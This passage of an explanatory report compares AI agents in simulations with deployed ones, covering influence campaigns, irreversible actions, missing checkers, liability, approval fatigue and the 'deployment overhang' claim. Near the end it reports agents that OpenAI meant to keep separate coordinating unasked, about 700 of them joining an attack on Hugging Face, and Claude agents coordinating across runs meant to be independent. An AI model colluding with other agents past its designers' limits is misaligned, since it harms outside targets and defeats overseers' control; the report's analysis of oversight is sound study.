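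Some of these operations used automation, mostly as a tool for the staff. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes operators in China who asked ChatGPT for social media posts and for code to automate logins and manage accounts on several platforms. They also had it polish their work reports, which suggests that they worked in an office with supervisors. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam that combined prompts typed by hand with an automated chatbot, a combination OpenAI calls unusual.

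These reports can't show how common fully automated campaigns are. OpenAI can report only the activity it detects on its own models. IO Factory ran on a model that anyone can download, so a real campaign built the same way could operate without an account at any AI company. In the known cases, experienced operators with access to capable models still chose to keep people in many roles.

### What changes outside a simulation

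Real audiences are much harder to reach than simulated ones. Simulated users in the USC study saw posts in every round, but real people can scroll past a post, lose interest or never see it. The AI Village raised less money in its second year partly because fewer people were watching.

A failed run in a simulation wastes mainly computing time. In deployed systems, mistakes can be expensive, and reviewing the output takes time from the experts whose work the agents support. Pan and colleagues found that companies considered the cost of running models negligible beside these experts' pay. Many companies can wait for a reviewer, since 66% of the survey's respondents allowed their agents minutes or longer to respond, but a voice agent on a phone call can't pause for approval in the same way.

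Deployed agents also have adversaries. Nobody in the USC simulation was trying to find and remove the campaign's accounts. When Anthropic discovered the espionage campaign, it spent ten days tracing the operation, banning accounts and warning targets. A company's own agents face outsiders who try to trick them, as the researchers in *Agents of Chaos* did. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 69% of systems retrieved confidential data, but the interviewed teams put correct output ahead of security. For security, they relied mostly on limiting what their agents could do.

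Some real actions are irreversible. Olejnik and colleagues could rerun IO Factory with the same simulated users and no campaign, but a company can't unsend an email to see what would have happened without it. Irreversible actions made up 0.8% of the just under one million actions that Anthropic sampled, or about 8,000. Anthropic couldn't separate real use from testing, so some of these may have affected nobody.

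Outside programming, agents often have no automatic checker. IO Factory's formula and Lean both gave immediate feedback, but the insurance agent in Pan and colleagues' study gets feedback much later, when someone loses money or a patient's approval is delayed. The developers of 15 of the 20 systems had no standard set of tasks with known answers for testing changes, and relied instead on users' reactions, experts' opinions and comparisons between versions in live use. Slow feedback makes it harder to learn how much freedom an agent can handle safely.

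Somebody has to take legal responsibility for a deployed system. Reid and colleagues argue that an identifiable party should answer for each agent's actions and for the limits placed on it. Dismissal and liability can deter an employee but not an agent. When several agents contribute to a harmful result, investigators may struggle to tell which one caused it, and sometimes no single agent did. Firms in regulated industries such as finance have responded by giving customer-facing agents narrow jobs, like extracting information from submitted documents.

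Requiring human approval doesn't fully solve this problem. Someone who has approved 50 commands in a row and barely reads the next one may be formally responsible for it without exercising much control.

These differences matter for Anthropic's claim that its usage data show a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Anthropic cites an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a person nearly five hours. It acknowledges that this figure measures the difficulty of a task, while its own data measure how long an agent runs. The estimate is also for a 50% success rate, whereas a company may need an agent to be right nearly every time in everyday use, so part of the apparent overhang may be sensible caution.

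People have also been giving agents more freedom. Among Anthropic's staff, average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. In August 2026, the company changed the default so that most individual users and small teams are no longer asked to approve each action. Pan and colleagues conducted their interviews in 2025, when companies were using models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o3, so their figures probably understate the autonomy of agents in late 2026.

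### Coordination that nobody designed

Agents with access to real systems can also coordinate more than their designers intended. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep separate coordinated without being asked to, and about 700 of them joined an attack on another company, Hugging Face. Anderson describes a UK AI Security Institute test in which Claude agents coordinated across runs that were supposed to be independent.

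A survey of how companies organize their agents would not reveal this kind of coordination, and testing each agent alone might not predict it. Anderson argues that a group may lack the safety properties of its members and may be able to do things that no member could do alone. He found hardly any tests of groups in the safety documents that AI companies publish with new models. The only ones were a simulated business competition and some basic tests for Claude Opus 5.

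Reid and colleagues warn that failures can spread through a group of agents faster than people can respond, and that approval requests can overwhelm the people who handle them. They recommend relying more on automatic limits. These would have to cover what agents can send to one another, including through shared files and tools that people don't think of as ways to communicate.
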